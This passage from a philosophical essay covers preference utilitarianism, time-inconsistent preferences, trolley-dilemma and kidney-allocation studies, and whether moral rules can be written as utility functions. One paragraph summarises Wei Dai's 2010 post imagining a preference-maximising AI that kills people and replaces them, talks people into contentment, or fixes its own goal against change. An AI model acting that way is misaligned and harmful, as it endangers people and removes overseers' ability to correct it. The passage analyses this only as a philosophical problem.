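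This gives clear answers, but Hare had good reasons not to dismiss every preference about a later time. In the earlier essay he considered a dying man who wants above all for his children not to starve after he dies. Hare thought that someone who promised to look after the children and then didn't would harm the man's interests, even though he was dead. The man has no then-for-then preference about his children, because by then he has no preferences. If his wish counts, now-for-then preferences can matter, and we need a reason to count his and not the boy's.

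Heathwood's remedy is to count a desire only if the person still has it when she gets what she wants. On this rule, the fifty-year-old stays at home, and the man with the passing taste for pushpin gets poetry. It isn't clear what the rule implies about desires for the past or future, and Heathwood prefers a theory on which welfare consists in believing, while one has a desire, that it is satisfied. On this theory, it is good for the boy to look forward confidently to his roller coaster and good for him at fifty to believe he is staying at home, and the two beliefs don't conflict. But the theory also implies that, other things being equal, a writer who falsely believes her novel has succeeded is as well off as one whose novel really has, even though someone who wants to have written a good book wants more than the belief that she has.

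In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit thought it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it, than to add up all satisfied desires. He imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes a person wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. She will have a free supply for life. If welfare were the total of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would benefit her greatly, because she would have a strong desire satisfied every day. Yet most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even if each craving were promptly satisfied.

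Relying on global preferences also makes passing moods less important, such as the woman's wish for television at nine. But global preferences can change too, as the prospective parent's would. Bykvist, who also gives priority to attitudes towards whole lives, describes a philosopher choosing between a post at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life he chose, he would come to prefer it to the other. In another of Bykvist's cases, a person would prefer to be unmarried if he married, and to be married if he didn't.

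Bykvist shows that such cases can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a woman could lead life A or life B. The table gives her attitude to each, where a positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she is against it, and 0 means she is neutral.

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

If a life is good for a person only when she favours it while leading it, life B is good for her and life A is not, so A can't be better than B. But she prefers A to B whichever life she leads, so if her preferences determine which life is better for her, A is better. These two principles conflict, and Bykvist keeps the first and rejects the second. He considers only how she feels about a life while leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. Life A then counts as 0 and life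 B as 6, so she should choose B.

This proposal compares the attitude of a woman leading life A with that of a woman leading life B, so it needs a common scale for the two attitudes, though not a single ranking of the two lives. By this standard, a person might also do best to take Pettigrew's grass-counting pill. Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so the proposal by itself doesn't settle the case of the sceptic, whose attitude changes within a single life.

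All four proposals use only attitudes that people have or would have. They differ in which attitudes they give authority, and a person may have no preference about that, or one that changes along with the rest. Pettigrew's weighted averages of selves leave a similar choice open, since the weights must be chosen. So preference utilitarians have to add something to people's preferences, as Harsanyi did when he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum even if they survived all correction. The addition isn't always arbitrary. Most of the proposals give no weight to the boy's wish, and that is easy to defend. The difficult cases are those like the sceptic's, in which the earlier preference expressed a settled view of how to live.

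### When the people themselves change

A sum of preferences can be inconsistent over time even if no individual ever changes her mind. Suppose all ten people in a village want to keep a wood rather than replace it with a playing field. Sixty years later, ten other people live in the village, and all of them want the field. A planner who counts only the preferences of people alive at the time will at first intend to keep the wood for ever, but will later cut it down.

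Wei Dai's forum post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) begins with another user's question about whether it would be easier to make the world fit people's preferences or to change the preferences. Wei Dai imagined an extremely capable AI told to maximise preference satisfaction, and compared three ways of specifying whose preferences count.

| Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
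|---|---|
| Everyone who exists at any time in the history that results | The AI may kill everyone and create people who are easier to please, or talk the living into being content. |
| Everyone alive when the AI makes a decision | The AI's goal changes as people are born and die. |
| Everyone alive at one fixed date | The people alive on an arbitrary date determine the whole future. |

The second rule would turn into the third if the AI could alter its own goal. The AI would best satisfy the preferences of the people alive now by preventing any later change in whose preferences it served. Likewise, the village planner would best satisfy the first villagers' preferences by passing a law that nobody could repeal.

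One reader of the post replied that the people alive at the fixed date may care about later generations. That would soften the result, but later people would then count only as much as the earlier ones wanted them to. Wei Dai was more hopeful about economist Robin Hanson's approach, which considers past, future and merely possible people, but noted that Hanson had not worked out how to weight them. Another reader pointed out that if all logically possible utility functions had equal weight, they would cancel out, because each has an opposite.

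Changes in population size cause a separate problem. If Ann and Ben each have a utility of 10 and a third person would have 4, adding her raises the total from 20 to 24 but lowers the average from 10 to 8. Hare preferred the total and Harsanyi the average. Harsanyi's theorem can't be used to choose between them, because it assumes a fixed group of people. Utilitarians who count pleasure instead of preferences face the same choice, and might also have to approve of replacing people with happier ones.

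### Diamond's objection to a consistent social ranking

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about the judge. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney, only one is available, and it would be equally good for either of them to have it. If the judge's ranking satisfies the independence axiom, tossing a coin for the kidney is as good as giving it to Ann outright, because either result is as good as Ann getting it. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives Ben a fair chance.

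Diamond's objection differs from the complaint that adding up utilities ignores equality. A judge who cares about equality may prefer giving Ann and Ben 10 each for certain to tossing a coin to decide which of them gets 20, because the toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing. That judge can satisfy independence but has to give up the Pareto condition for lotteries, since Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the two options. Diamond's judge has to give up independence instead, and can still accept the Pareto condition.

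Utilitarians can reply that Diamond leaves unfairness out of the outcomes. If Ann gets the kidney without a toss, Ben has been treated unfairly, and this makes the result worse than if she had won it fairly. Suppose the unfairness counts as a loss of 0.3 and the kidney as a gain of 1. Giving it to Ann outright then scores 0.7, and both results of the toss score 1, so the judge can prefer the toss without violating independence. This is redescription again, but it passes Broome's test, because unfairness is a good reason to think an outcome worse. However, the reply requires the judge to consider how Ann and Ben came to have their shares, as well as the shares themselves.

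If a judge rejects the reply and Ann wins the toss, the judge still prefers tossing again to giving her the kidney, so Ben could demand another toss every time he lost. The economist Mark Machina discussed a similar case in 1989, in which a mother has one treat for two children. She can sensibly refuse a second toss because the losing child has had his chance. But she then treats the earlier toss as relevant to what she should do now, much as the redescription does.

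Harsanyi defended the judge's consistency more directly, arguing that someone deciding for a whole society should meet standards of rationality at least as high as those she meets in her own affairs. The argument is weaker than it looks because defenders of resolute choice dispute that the independence axiom binds a person's own choices, and because fairness between people may matter in ways that have no counterpart within one person's life.

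### How utilitarians can answer the charge

Much of the charge doesn't apply to utilitarians who don't define welfare by preferences. Hedonists define it by pleasure and the absence of pain, and objective-list theorists by goods such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not a person wants them. A hedonist would ask how much comfort the priest would bring the dying sceptic, and whether practising or television would bring the woman more pleasure in the long run. Answering these questions doesn't require either person to rank the options consistently.

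Harsanyi rejected hedonism because people often want things other than pleasant feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, usually wants to please the friend more than herself. He also thought it unclear which states of mind are valuable in themselves. Hedonists and objective-list theorists avoid the problem of inconsistent preferences by allowing that people can be wrong about their own good, but many preference utilitarians are unwilling to accept that.

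To add up pleasure over a life, hedonists also have to assume that the value of one day's pleasure doesn't depend on the pleasure of other days. Nine days on which pleasure rises steadily from 1 to 9 have the same total, 45, as nine days on which it falls from 9 to 1, or nine days at 5. Someone who thinks a life is better if it improves will deny that these are equally good. But that is a dispute about what makes a life good, and people's changing preferences don't show that the hedonist is wrong.

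Another answer is that consistency is a standard for moral judgment and doesn't describe how people choose. Harsanyi distinguished the personal preferences that guide a person's everyday behaviour from the moral preferences she has in the possibly rare moments when she makes herself consider everyone's interests impartially. A doctor who ranks the same patients differently before and after lunch has reason to want a single standard, even if she can't always keep to it.

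This is a good defence of the judge's ranking, but it doesn't cover the individual preferences that go into it. Sen and Williams also question whether moral judgment needs a single standard. They argue that we can't just assume a rational person must judge all her decisions by one criterion, because she may have several values that can't be fully compared. They find a single criterion more plausible for public decisions, since a modern, open society needs general rules that officials can explain.

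Utilitarians can also recommend simple rules for everyday life. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. People mostly rely on general principles they learned in childhood, such as keeping promises, and are very reluctant to break them. They turn to utilitarian reasoning when principles conflict, when a situation is very unusual, or when choosing which principles to teach. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge who could work out the best act in every case. The archangel would still bring up ordinary children on general principles, because the children would lack the time, information and self-control to calculate well.

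Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian, meaning that he judged an act by whether it followed the rule that would do the most good if everyone with the same outlook followed it. He illustrated the advantage of this approach with a vote in which 1,000 people support an important measure and 800 oppose it. If each supporter votes only when her own vote is likely to decide the result, hardly any of them will vote, and the measure will fail. If they look for the best rule for all supporters to follow, they will all vote, and it will pass. Similarly, breaking a promise whenever this does slightly more good may cause little harm each time, but promises would be much less useful if everyone knew that people did this.

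Harsanyi also left room for people to do as they like, because he thought freedom from constant moral demands has value in itself. If one way of spending an evening would produce 100 units of utility for society and another 95, and free choice is worth 8, both are permissible. The woman with the piano could then watch television without having to show that practising would do less good.

Rules reduce the need for a complete utility function for each person. For example, a hospital could adopt a rule to follow a patient's latest clear request. If a man who had been a religious sceptic for forty years became afraid and asked for a priest, the hospital would call one without weighing his earlier convictions against his present fear. It would still have to judge whether this rule serves patients better than one that gives more weight to written instructions from earlier in life, but it would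 need only a rough idea of how patients in general would fare under each rule.

Rules can still fail in cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives the example of an ambulance that needs to enter a park to reach an injured person, although a rule forbids vehicles there. The driver should break the rule, and doesn't need a full ranking of anyone's preferences to see why. The sceptic's case would be harder if he had foreseen his change of heart and had asked the doctors in writing to ignore it. They would then have to weigh his earlier wish against his present one to decide whether to make an exception for him.

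## How people make moral judgements

Doctors who follow a dying patient's written instructions may do so because they expect it to do the most good, or because they promised to. Many deontologists think everyday morality mostly works in the second way, and that people keep promises, tell the truth and avoid harming others because they see these as duties, without first adding up everyone's welfare. This is a claim about how people think, so psychologists can test it.

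### Ross's duties

W. D. Ross's theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930) is the deontological theory closest to this claim. Ross listed duties to keep promises and tell the truth, make up for one's own wrongs, return favours, see that people get what they deserve, help others, improve oneself, and not harm anyone. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each is a real reason to act but another duty can outweigh it.

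Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way she has a chance to prevent a serious accident. An absolute rule against breaking promises would require her to walk on. Ross thought she should stop and help, though she would then owe her friend something for the broken promise.

A utilitarian would also stop. The two theories disagree when the results are closer. Ross imagined that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. A utilitarian has to break the promise, unless doing so has further bad effects. Ross thought such a small gain did not justify breaking it but a much larger one would, though he did not say how large. He held that the duty not to harm is generally stronger than the duty to help, but otherwise people have to judge each case individually.

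Ross's theory allows exceptions, so it fits ordinary behaviour more easily than absolute rules do. This also makes it harder to test, since many answers to a dilemma fit some way of weighing the duties. It still implies that people will sometimes accept a worse total result to avoid breaking a promise or harming someone.

### Trolleys and trust

Most of the evidence comes from variations on a story in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* reports the usual finding that most people would divert the trolley but only a minority would push the stranger. Both acts kill one person to save five, so a utilitarian who considers only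 those lives should treat them alike.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries. On average, 81 per cent accepted diverting the trolley and 51 per cent accepted pushing the stranger. In a third version, where the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person, 72 per cent accepted diverting it. In every country, acceptance was highest for the original diversion, lower for the loop and lowest for the push. The participants were visitors to a website, so the percentages may not represent their countries, but this is unlikely to explain why the order was the same in all 42.

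Two years later, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated some earlier American experiments in 45 countries. In every cultural group they compared, people objected more to a sacrifice that required physical force, such as a push, than to one that did not. So people respond to more than the number of deaths. But this doesn't clearly support deontology, because few deontologists think it matters in itself whether a killer uses his hands or a switch.

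Studies of trust suggest that people might value a sense of duty in others because it is risky to rely on someone who keeps promises only when that produces the most good. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett had participants read how other people had answered dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, then play a game with them. A participant could hand over money, which the experimenters increased, and the other person decided how much to give back. Participants tended to place more trust in people who had refused to make the sacrifice, and handed them more money.

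However, people trust some of what utilitarians recommend. In 2021, Everett and colleagues published an experiment with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries about leaders' decisions in the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders lost trust if they were willing to harm some people to save more, but gained trust if they gave everyone's welfare equal weight. People seem to want leaders who are impartial but also respect limits on what they may do to anyone. Ross's list of duties allows for both, since it includes helping others.

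### What sacrificial dilemmas leave out

A dilemma that weighs one life against five can't distinguish Ross's theory from its rivals. Suppose a woman thinks killing one person is as bad as failing to save four. She would push the stranger to save five people, as a utilitarian would, but not to save three. Someone who thinks killing one person is as bad as failing to save ten would refuse in both cases, and so would someone who thinks no number of lives could justify killing. To tell these people apart, a researcher has to vary the number of lives that could be saved.

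The reasons behind an answer matter too. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Carron, Blanc et al., 2023) summarises criticisms by the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argued that people solve these dilemmas with common-sense ideas of justice and fairness rather than either philosophical theory. Kahane and others also found that people with antisocial traits choose the sacrifice more often, apparently because harming someone bothers them less. Someone who feels no unease about pushing the stranger may also care little about the five people on the track.

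Kahane and his colleagues separately measured people's willingness to harm an innocent person for the greater good and their impartial concern for everyone. To test impartial concern, they ask, for example, whether people agree that a person must sacrifice her own leg if this is the only way to save a stranger's life. A utilitarian should score high on both measures. But people with more psychopathic traits tend to score higher on willingness to harm and lower on impartial concern, and some studies found no significant correlation between the two scores. Trolley dilemmas mostly measure willingness to harm, so they provide little evidence about whether people accept the impartial concern that utilitarianism also requires.

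Dilemmas like the trolley problem also force an extreme answer, because a person must either push the stranger or not. In ordinary life, a woman with duties to both her sick brother and her employer can compromise by leaving work early.

### Bombing civilians to end a war

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma that allows intermediate answers. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, whose rulers started it against their people's wishes. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers, all conscripts, will die. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also bomb less, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. For example, 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers might die.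 Participants chose the result that felt morally right.

The 1,745 American participants each judged 21 scenarios of this kind twice, once with the story above and once with a version in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing the civilians always reduced total deaths. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes.

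With the original story, 14 per cent of participants spared all the civilians every time, as an absolute rule against killing them requires. Another 17 per cent minimised total deaths every time, and 6 per cent switched between the two extremes. The remaining 64 per cent chose an intermediate answer at least once (figures total 101 because of rounding). These answers were rarely mistakes, since people who compromised typically did so many times and were more willing to sacrifice civilians when each death saved more soldiers.

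Guzmán and colleagues then used GARP to test whether a single utility function could account for each person's answers. The following two scenarios, with numbers in millions, show how someone could fail.

| Scenario | Available results (civilians spared, soldiers saved) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million soldiers at risk | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 7 million soldiers at risk | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |

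In the first scenario, she chose (0, 6) over (1, 4). Since (1, 4) saves more soldiers than (1, 3) and spares as many civilians, it is the better of the two, so (0, 6) must seem more right to her than (1, 3). In the second scenario, she chose (1, 3) over (0, 7). Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), (1, 3) must seem more right to her than (0, 6). These two rankings contradict each other, so no function that rises with the number of lives saved fits both choices.

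Across the 21 scenarios, a person could commit up to 152 violations. In the original story, most people committed none, including most of those who compromised.

| Whose answers | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated people who mixed different participants' answers | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
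| Simulated people who answered at random | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

The simulated people in the third row responded to the numbers of lives at stake as participants did on average, but their answers did not reflect any one person's priorities. Their poor results suggest that each real participant weighed soldiers against civilians consistently.

### A function for one situation

Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind builds what they call a rightness function, which gives higher numbers to results that feel more right. They fitted such a function to participants' average answers. One of its two parameters was close to 2 in every version of the story. If it is exactly 2, the function is

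v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The square roots favour compromise, because each further million lives on one side adds less than the million before. The estimate of α was 0.61 for the original story, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

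The change in α can change which result scores highest. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers at risk, the scores are as follows.

| Civilians spared, soldiers saved (millions) | Soldiers conscripted (α = 0.61) | Soldiers volunteered (α = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 1, 4 | 2.03 | 1.79 |
| 0, 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The best choice is to spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers if the soldiers are conscripts, or to spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers if they are volunteers. Seventy-eight per cent of participants changed some of their answers between the two versions they judged. Of these, 49 per cent still committed no violations in either version, and 86 per cent committed seven or fewer in each.

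According to Guzmán and colleagues, the mind constructs the function for the situation at hand, uses it to pick the available result that is most right, and then discards it. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people can make consistent trade-offs within one kind of case, but it doesn't show that anyone has a single function covering wars, promises and sick relatives.

This doesn't rule out a single utility function either. Someone could write a larger function that also accounts for who was willing to fight. This redescription would meet Broome's standard, since consent is a good reason to judge a death differently. But the larger function would still cover only this war, and each new kind of dilemma would bring more facts that might matter.

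### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as refuting the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. According to *On the Wrong Track*, the theory consists of two separate claims: that automatic processes produce deontological judgements, and that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. In 2012, Greene and Fiery Cushman speculated that some dilemmas feel intractable because the automatic response is an absolute demand that can't be weighed against anything. Guzmán and colleagues inferred that people who felt such a demand would never choose to kill only some of the civilians.

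Greene answered in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023) that his theory does not rule out compromise judgements. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues responded in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that he had missed their main point. They had argued that his theory can't explain compromises that are consistent with one another, and he had not disputed this.

The experiment counts heavily against the idea of an absolute demand, at least for this dilemma, because 71 per cent of participants compromised in at least one version of the story. The argument that conscious reasoning can't explain the consistency is weaker. Guzmán and colleagues reason that a person would have to check each answer against hundreds of comparisons implied by her earlier ones. But she could simply spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers each time, without remembering any earlier answers. If she can always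 choose that exact split, she never violates GARP, because her choices maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. This rule doesn't fit the average answers, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, it shows that consistent compromises need not come from an unconscious calculation.

Most participants treated harming civilians as a serious wrong that saving enough lives could partly outweigh. This fits Ross's theory, but it doesn't show how the mind produces these judgements.

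### The same dilemma a week later

People expect moral judgements to be more stable than tastes. Nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday, with no new reason, seems to have made a mistake. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later they answered again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

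On average, 14 per cent of answers crossed the scale's midpoint, and these changes were large, at about 3.6 points. More than half the participants reversed their answer to at least one dilemma, so the changes did not come from a few careless people. Reversals ranged from 8 per cent of answers in the most stable case, about a surgeon who could kill one patient for organs, to 20 per cent in the least stable.

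Reversals in moral judgement wouldn't worry philosophers if people had thought again and found better answers. To test whether they had, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same questions a third time about a week later, and 241 people gave usable answers. Someone who answers yes, no, no may have reconsidered, but someone who answers yes, no, yes probably hasn't. People who had reversed an answer between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse again. About 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

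Someone who can't decide may answer differently each time without having changed their values. Participants may also have paid less attention to an online questionnaire than they would to a real decision. The study suggests that a single answer is poor evidence of whether someone is a utilitarian or a deontologist, but it doesn't show that people would reverse real decisions at the same rate.

### Noise and reconsideration

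In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave participants a more realistic choice: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight facts, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, including the same six comparisons twice in every session. The researchers analysed data from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

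Participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. If each answer is independent of the others, someone who does so 20 per cent of the time would give different answers on 32 per cent of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). At 6 per cent, the figure is about 11 per cent. Answers to the harder comparisons therefore changed at least as often as answers in the trolley study.

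Comparisons were less stable when several facts favoured each patient. That is what one would expect even from a person whose values never change. Suppose she scores each patient by a fixed formula, A's score exceeds B's by *d*, and her chance of choosing A is

1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

She chooses A 94 per cent of the time if *d* is 2.75, and 80 per cent of the time if the patients are closer and *d* is 1.4. She has a single utility function throughout, and her answers vary only because she applies it imperfectly.

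Random error of this kind can't explain everything Keswani and colleagues found. They fitted a separate formula to each person's choices in each session, and the formulas agreed less when more time had passed between sessions. Random error alone would make them disagree equally whatever the gap. The trend was slight, however, and the whole study lasted about two weeks.

Some participants came to rely more on the fact they cared about most. They may have worked out through practice what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the other seven facts. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact, perhaps because they hadn't settled their views or because they were answering quickly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and also need to know people's reasons.

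A change in judgement is more likely to be reconsideration if it lasts, if the person can explain it, and if she still endorses it when shown her earlier answer. None of these tests is conclusive, because a person can invent a reason afterwards and a lasting change may come from a lasting bias. They still give grounds for following some of her judgements over others without assuming that the latest is always best.

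### Rules as substitutes for bargaining

Although moral judgement involves much weighing, people also use rules. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose in *Resource-rational contractualism* that rules save effort. In their account, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate an arrangement that benefits them all. Since people can't negotiate every everyday decision, such as where to park a car, they imagine what others would agree to, or follow a rule that usually gives a similar result.

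Two-level utilitarians also treat rules as shortcuts, but their aim is the greatest total welfare, which can differ from what people would agree to. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben. Giving Ben all ten produces the highest total, $20, but Ann would not agree to it. A standard theory of bargaining, due to John Nash, predicts that they will agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains. If Ann gets *x* tokens, the product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 5. Ann then gets $5 and Ben $10, although the total is only $15.

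The same difference applies to promises. If the rule to keep them is a utilitarian shortcut, a person should break a promise whenever doing so clearly does more good. If the rule stands in for an agreement, she must keep the promise unless the person she promised releases her, or would if she could ask. The second view seems closer to how most people think about promises, and it gives a reason for the special weight Ross put on them.

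The account also predicts that people will set a rule aside more readily when the situation is unusual, because the rule was not made for it, or when the stakes are high, because avoiding a bad result is then worth the effort of thinking. They may also question a rule when they expect to gain from renegotiating it. For example, someone with influence over the boss might object to giving out offices by seniority.

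Exceptions should also depend on a rule's purpose. In a coffee shop, a customer who received the wrong drink can usually go to the front of the queue to replace it, but one who is merely in a hurry can't, even though both would gain from skipping the queue. Levine and colleagues explain the difference by the queue's purpose, which is to share out waiting fairly. The customer with the wrong drink has already waited, while the one in a hurry wants coffee without waiting.

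Some evidence supports the idea that people make moral judgements by imagining what those affected would agree to. In one experiment, participants judged a man who could earn a large sum by painting his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. Many thought this was acceptable if he gave the neighbour enough of the money. Imagining what the neighbour would accept explained their answers better than applying a fixed rule or adding up welfare did. But Levine and colleagues say several of their predictions still need testing, including how people infer a rule's purpose. The idea may also explain too much, since one can imagine an agreement behind almost any rule after the fact.

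The account does not cover all of morality. Levine and colleagues exclude some judgements about harmless acts, and they exclude parents' duties to their children because an infant has no bargaining power. They also point out that the weight a person gives others depends on the person's role. A teacher puts his pupils' needs ahead of his parents' at school, but puts his parents' needs first when he visits them for the holidays. No fixed set of weights describes him in both places, though a rule that accounts for his role might.

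### Whether common practice can justify a rule

Ordinary moral practice is closer to Ross's theory than to absolute rules or simple utilitarianism. People care about promises, consent and how a harm comes about, but many will accept some harm if enough lives depend on it. They don't always weigh these things the same way. Some of this variation may come from mistakes in applying stable values, and some from forming each judgement afresh.

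A close match with people's judgements would not by itself show that the rules are correct. If people mostly decide whether to push based on whether they have to use their hands, they may all be responding to something that doesn't matter. The fact that people would agree to a rule doesn't justify it either. Levine and colleagues give the example of a worker who accepts very low pay in terrible conditions because she has no better option. Both sides gain from the agreement, but many people would still call it unjust.

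How people judge one another in practice can still support a moral rule indirectly. If people trust those who keep their word and refuse to harm others, even a utilitarian has a reason to do both, because people who trust one another can achieve more together. A deontologist will find this support too weak, since it would disappear if promise-breakers came to be trusted just as much.

Ross treated the considered convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, much as a scientist treats observations. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such data are less trustworthy if the same person contradicts them a week later without a reason. This is a bigger problem for close dilemmas than for clear cases. Few people reversed their judgement of the surgeon, so a moral theory that implies he acts rightly needs a stronger defence than one that implies an unpopular answer about a trolley.

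## Whether moral rules can be written as a utility function

Few people think a surgeon may kill one patient for organs to save five, and some think he may not do it however many people it would save. Someone who accepts the absolute rule ranks every outcome in which he kills nobody above every outcome in which he kills someone, and compares lives saved only when the number of killings is the same. Decision theorists call such a ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Whether a utility function can represent the ranking depends on which quantities are compared and on whether the outcomes are certain.

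### Rules that outrank every benefit

Killings come in whole numbers, which makes a function easy to find. If the surgeon kills *k* people and saves *s*, one function that works is

u = *s*/(*s* + 1) − *k*.

The fraction is always less than 1, so no number of lives saved can make up for one killing. Killing one person to save a million has a utility just below 0, while killing nobody and saving nobody has a utility of exactly 0.

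A moral rule about something that varies continuously can be impossible to write as a utility function. Suppose a factory owner always chooses the plan that releases less poison into a river, and considers profit only when two plans release exactly the same amount. No utility function can represent her ranking, which has the structure of Debreu's 1954 counterexample. Suppose there are two plans for each quantity of poison between 0 and 1 litre, one with a profit of £1 and one with a profit of £2. The function must give the more profitable plan a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different quantities can't overlap, because both plans with less poison rank above both plans with more. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each quantity needs a fraction of its own. But there are more quantities than fractions, because all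 the fractions fit in a single endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every number between 0 and 1.

A utility function always exists if all the options can be put in a list, as they can if the owner measures poison in whole millilitres and profit in whole pence. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and each option's utility is the sum of the weights of all the options worse than it. A better option's sum includes every weight in a worse option's sum, plus the worse option's own weight, so the better option always gets the higher number. Since nobody measures anything with infinite precision, Debreu's result is not much of an obstacle in practice.

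Risk is a bigger problem. Suppose the surgeon can save one patient for certain without killing anyone, or take a gamble that will probably save five but has a small chance of ending with him killing someone to save them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires some probability of killing at which he finds the two options equally good. Under an absolute rule, no such probability exists, because the gamble is worse if there is any chance of killing and better if there is none. The function above therefore stops working once risk is involved. If the chance of killing is one in a thousand, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.832 and saving one patient has 0.5, so maximising expected utility would lead him to gamble even though the rule ranks the gamble lower.

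Giving killing a utility of minus infinity doesn't capture a rule against it, because a 1 per cent chance of killing would then be as bad as a 99 per cent chance. A person who follows the rule could instead use two functions, comparing options first by the chance of killing and then by their benefits only to break ties. But two options hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of killing, so the benefits would almost never affect the choice.

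### Turning rules into rankings

Many moral rules are less strict than this, and philosophers have tried to show that rankings of outcomes can reproduce them all. They call the method consequentialising. In 1993, James Dreier described it as taking whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under a theory and making it part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

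Treating broken promises as bad outcomes isn't enough to reproduce a constraint against breaking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If every broken promise is equally bad, Abe should break his, since one is better than two. Most people think he should keep it. Consequentialisers therefore usually give each person a separate ranking of outcomes. If Abe counts his own breach as −10 and anyone else's as −1, keeping his promise scores −2 and breaking it scores −10. A bystander who counts all three breaches equally would still prefer Abe to break his promise.

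People have consequentialised for different reasons. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021) that rankings relative to each agent account for constraints better than the usual deontological theories do. Jennie Louise concluded in 2004 that all moralists are now under "the consequentialist umbrella", and that the remaining question is whether value is the same for everyone. Seth Lazar rewrites his deontological theory as a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain.

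In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Brown showed that the method has limits. He treated a moral theory as a record of which outcomes each person may choose from any finite set. He proved that a single complete and transitive ranking of outcomes for everyone can reproduce this record if and only if three conditions hold.

- People who face the same options have the same permissions.
- At least one option is always permissible.
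- If someone may choose *x* but not *y* when both are available, she may never choose *y* when *x* is available.

Abe's constraint violates the first condition, because he and the bystander should choose differently between the same two outcomes. An absolute ban on breaking promises violates the second if someone has made two promises and can't keep both. Martin Peterson has suggested that a circular ranking could represent such a dilemma. If A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A, each option is worse than another, so all three are wrong. But no utility function can represent a circular ranking. Dreier would rather reject any theory that allows such dilemmas.

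The third condition rules out some common permissions. Many people think a person may sacrifice her own welfare even if this lowers the total. Ted Sider proposed a theory on which an act is permissible if it produces either the most welfare overall or the most for everyone except the agent. Suppose a woman can give her friend and herself 1 unit of welfare each (A), give 1 unit only to her friend (B), or give 1 unit only to herself (C). She may choose A or B but not C. If A is unavailable, B and C tie for the highest total, so she may choose either. Consequentialisers can reproduce this by using two rankings and forbidding an act only if some alternative ranks higher on both, but then no single function represents the theory.

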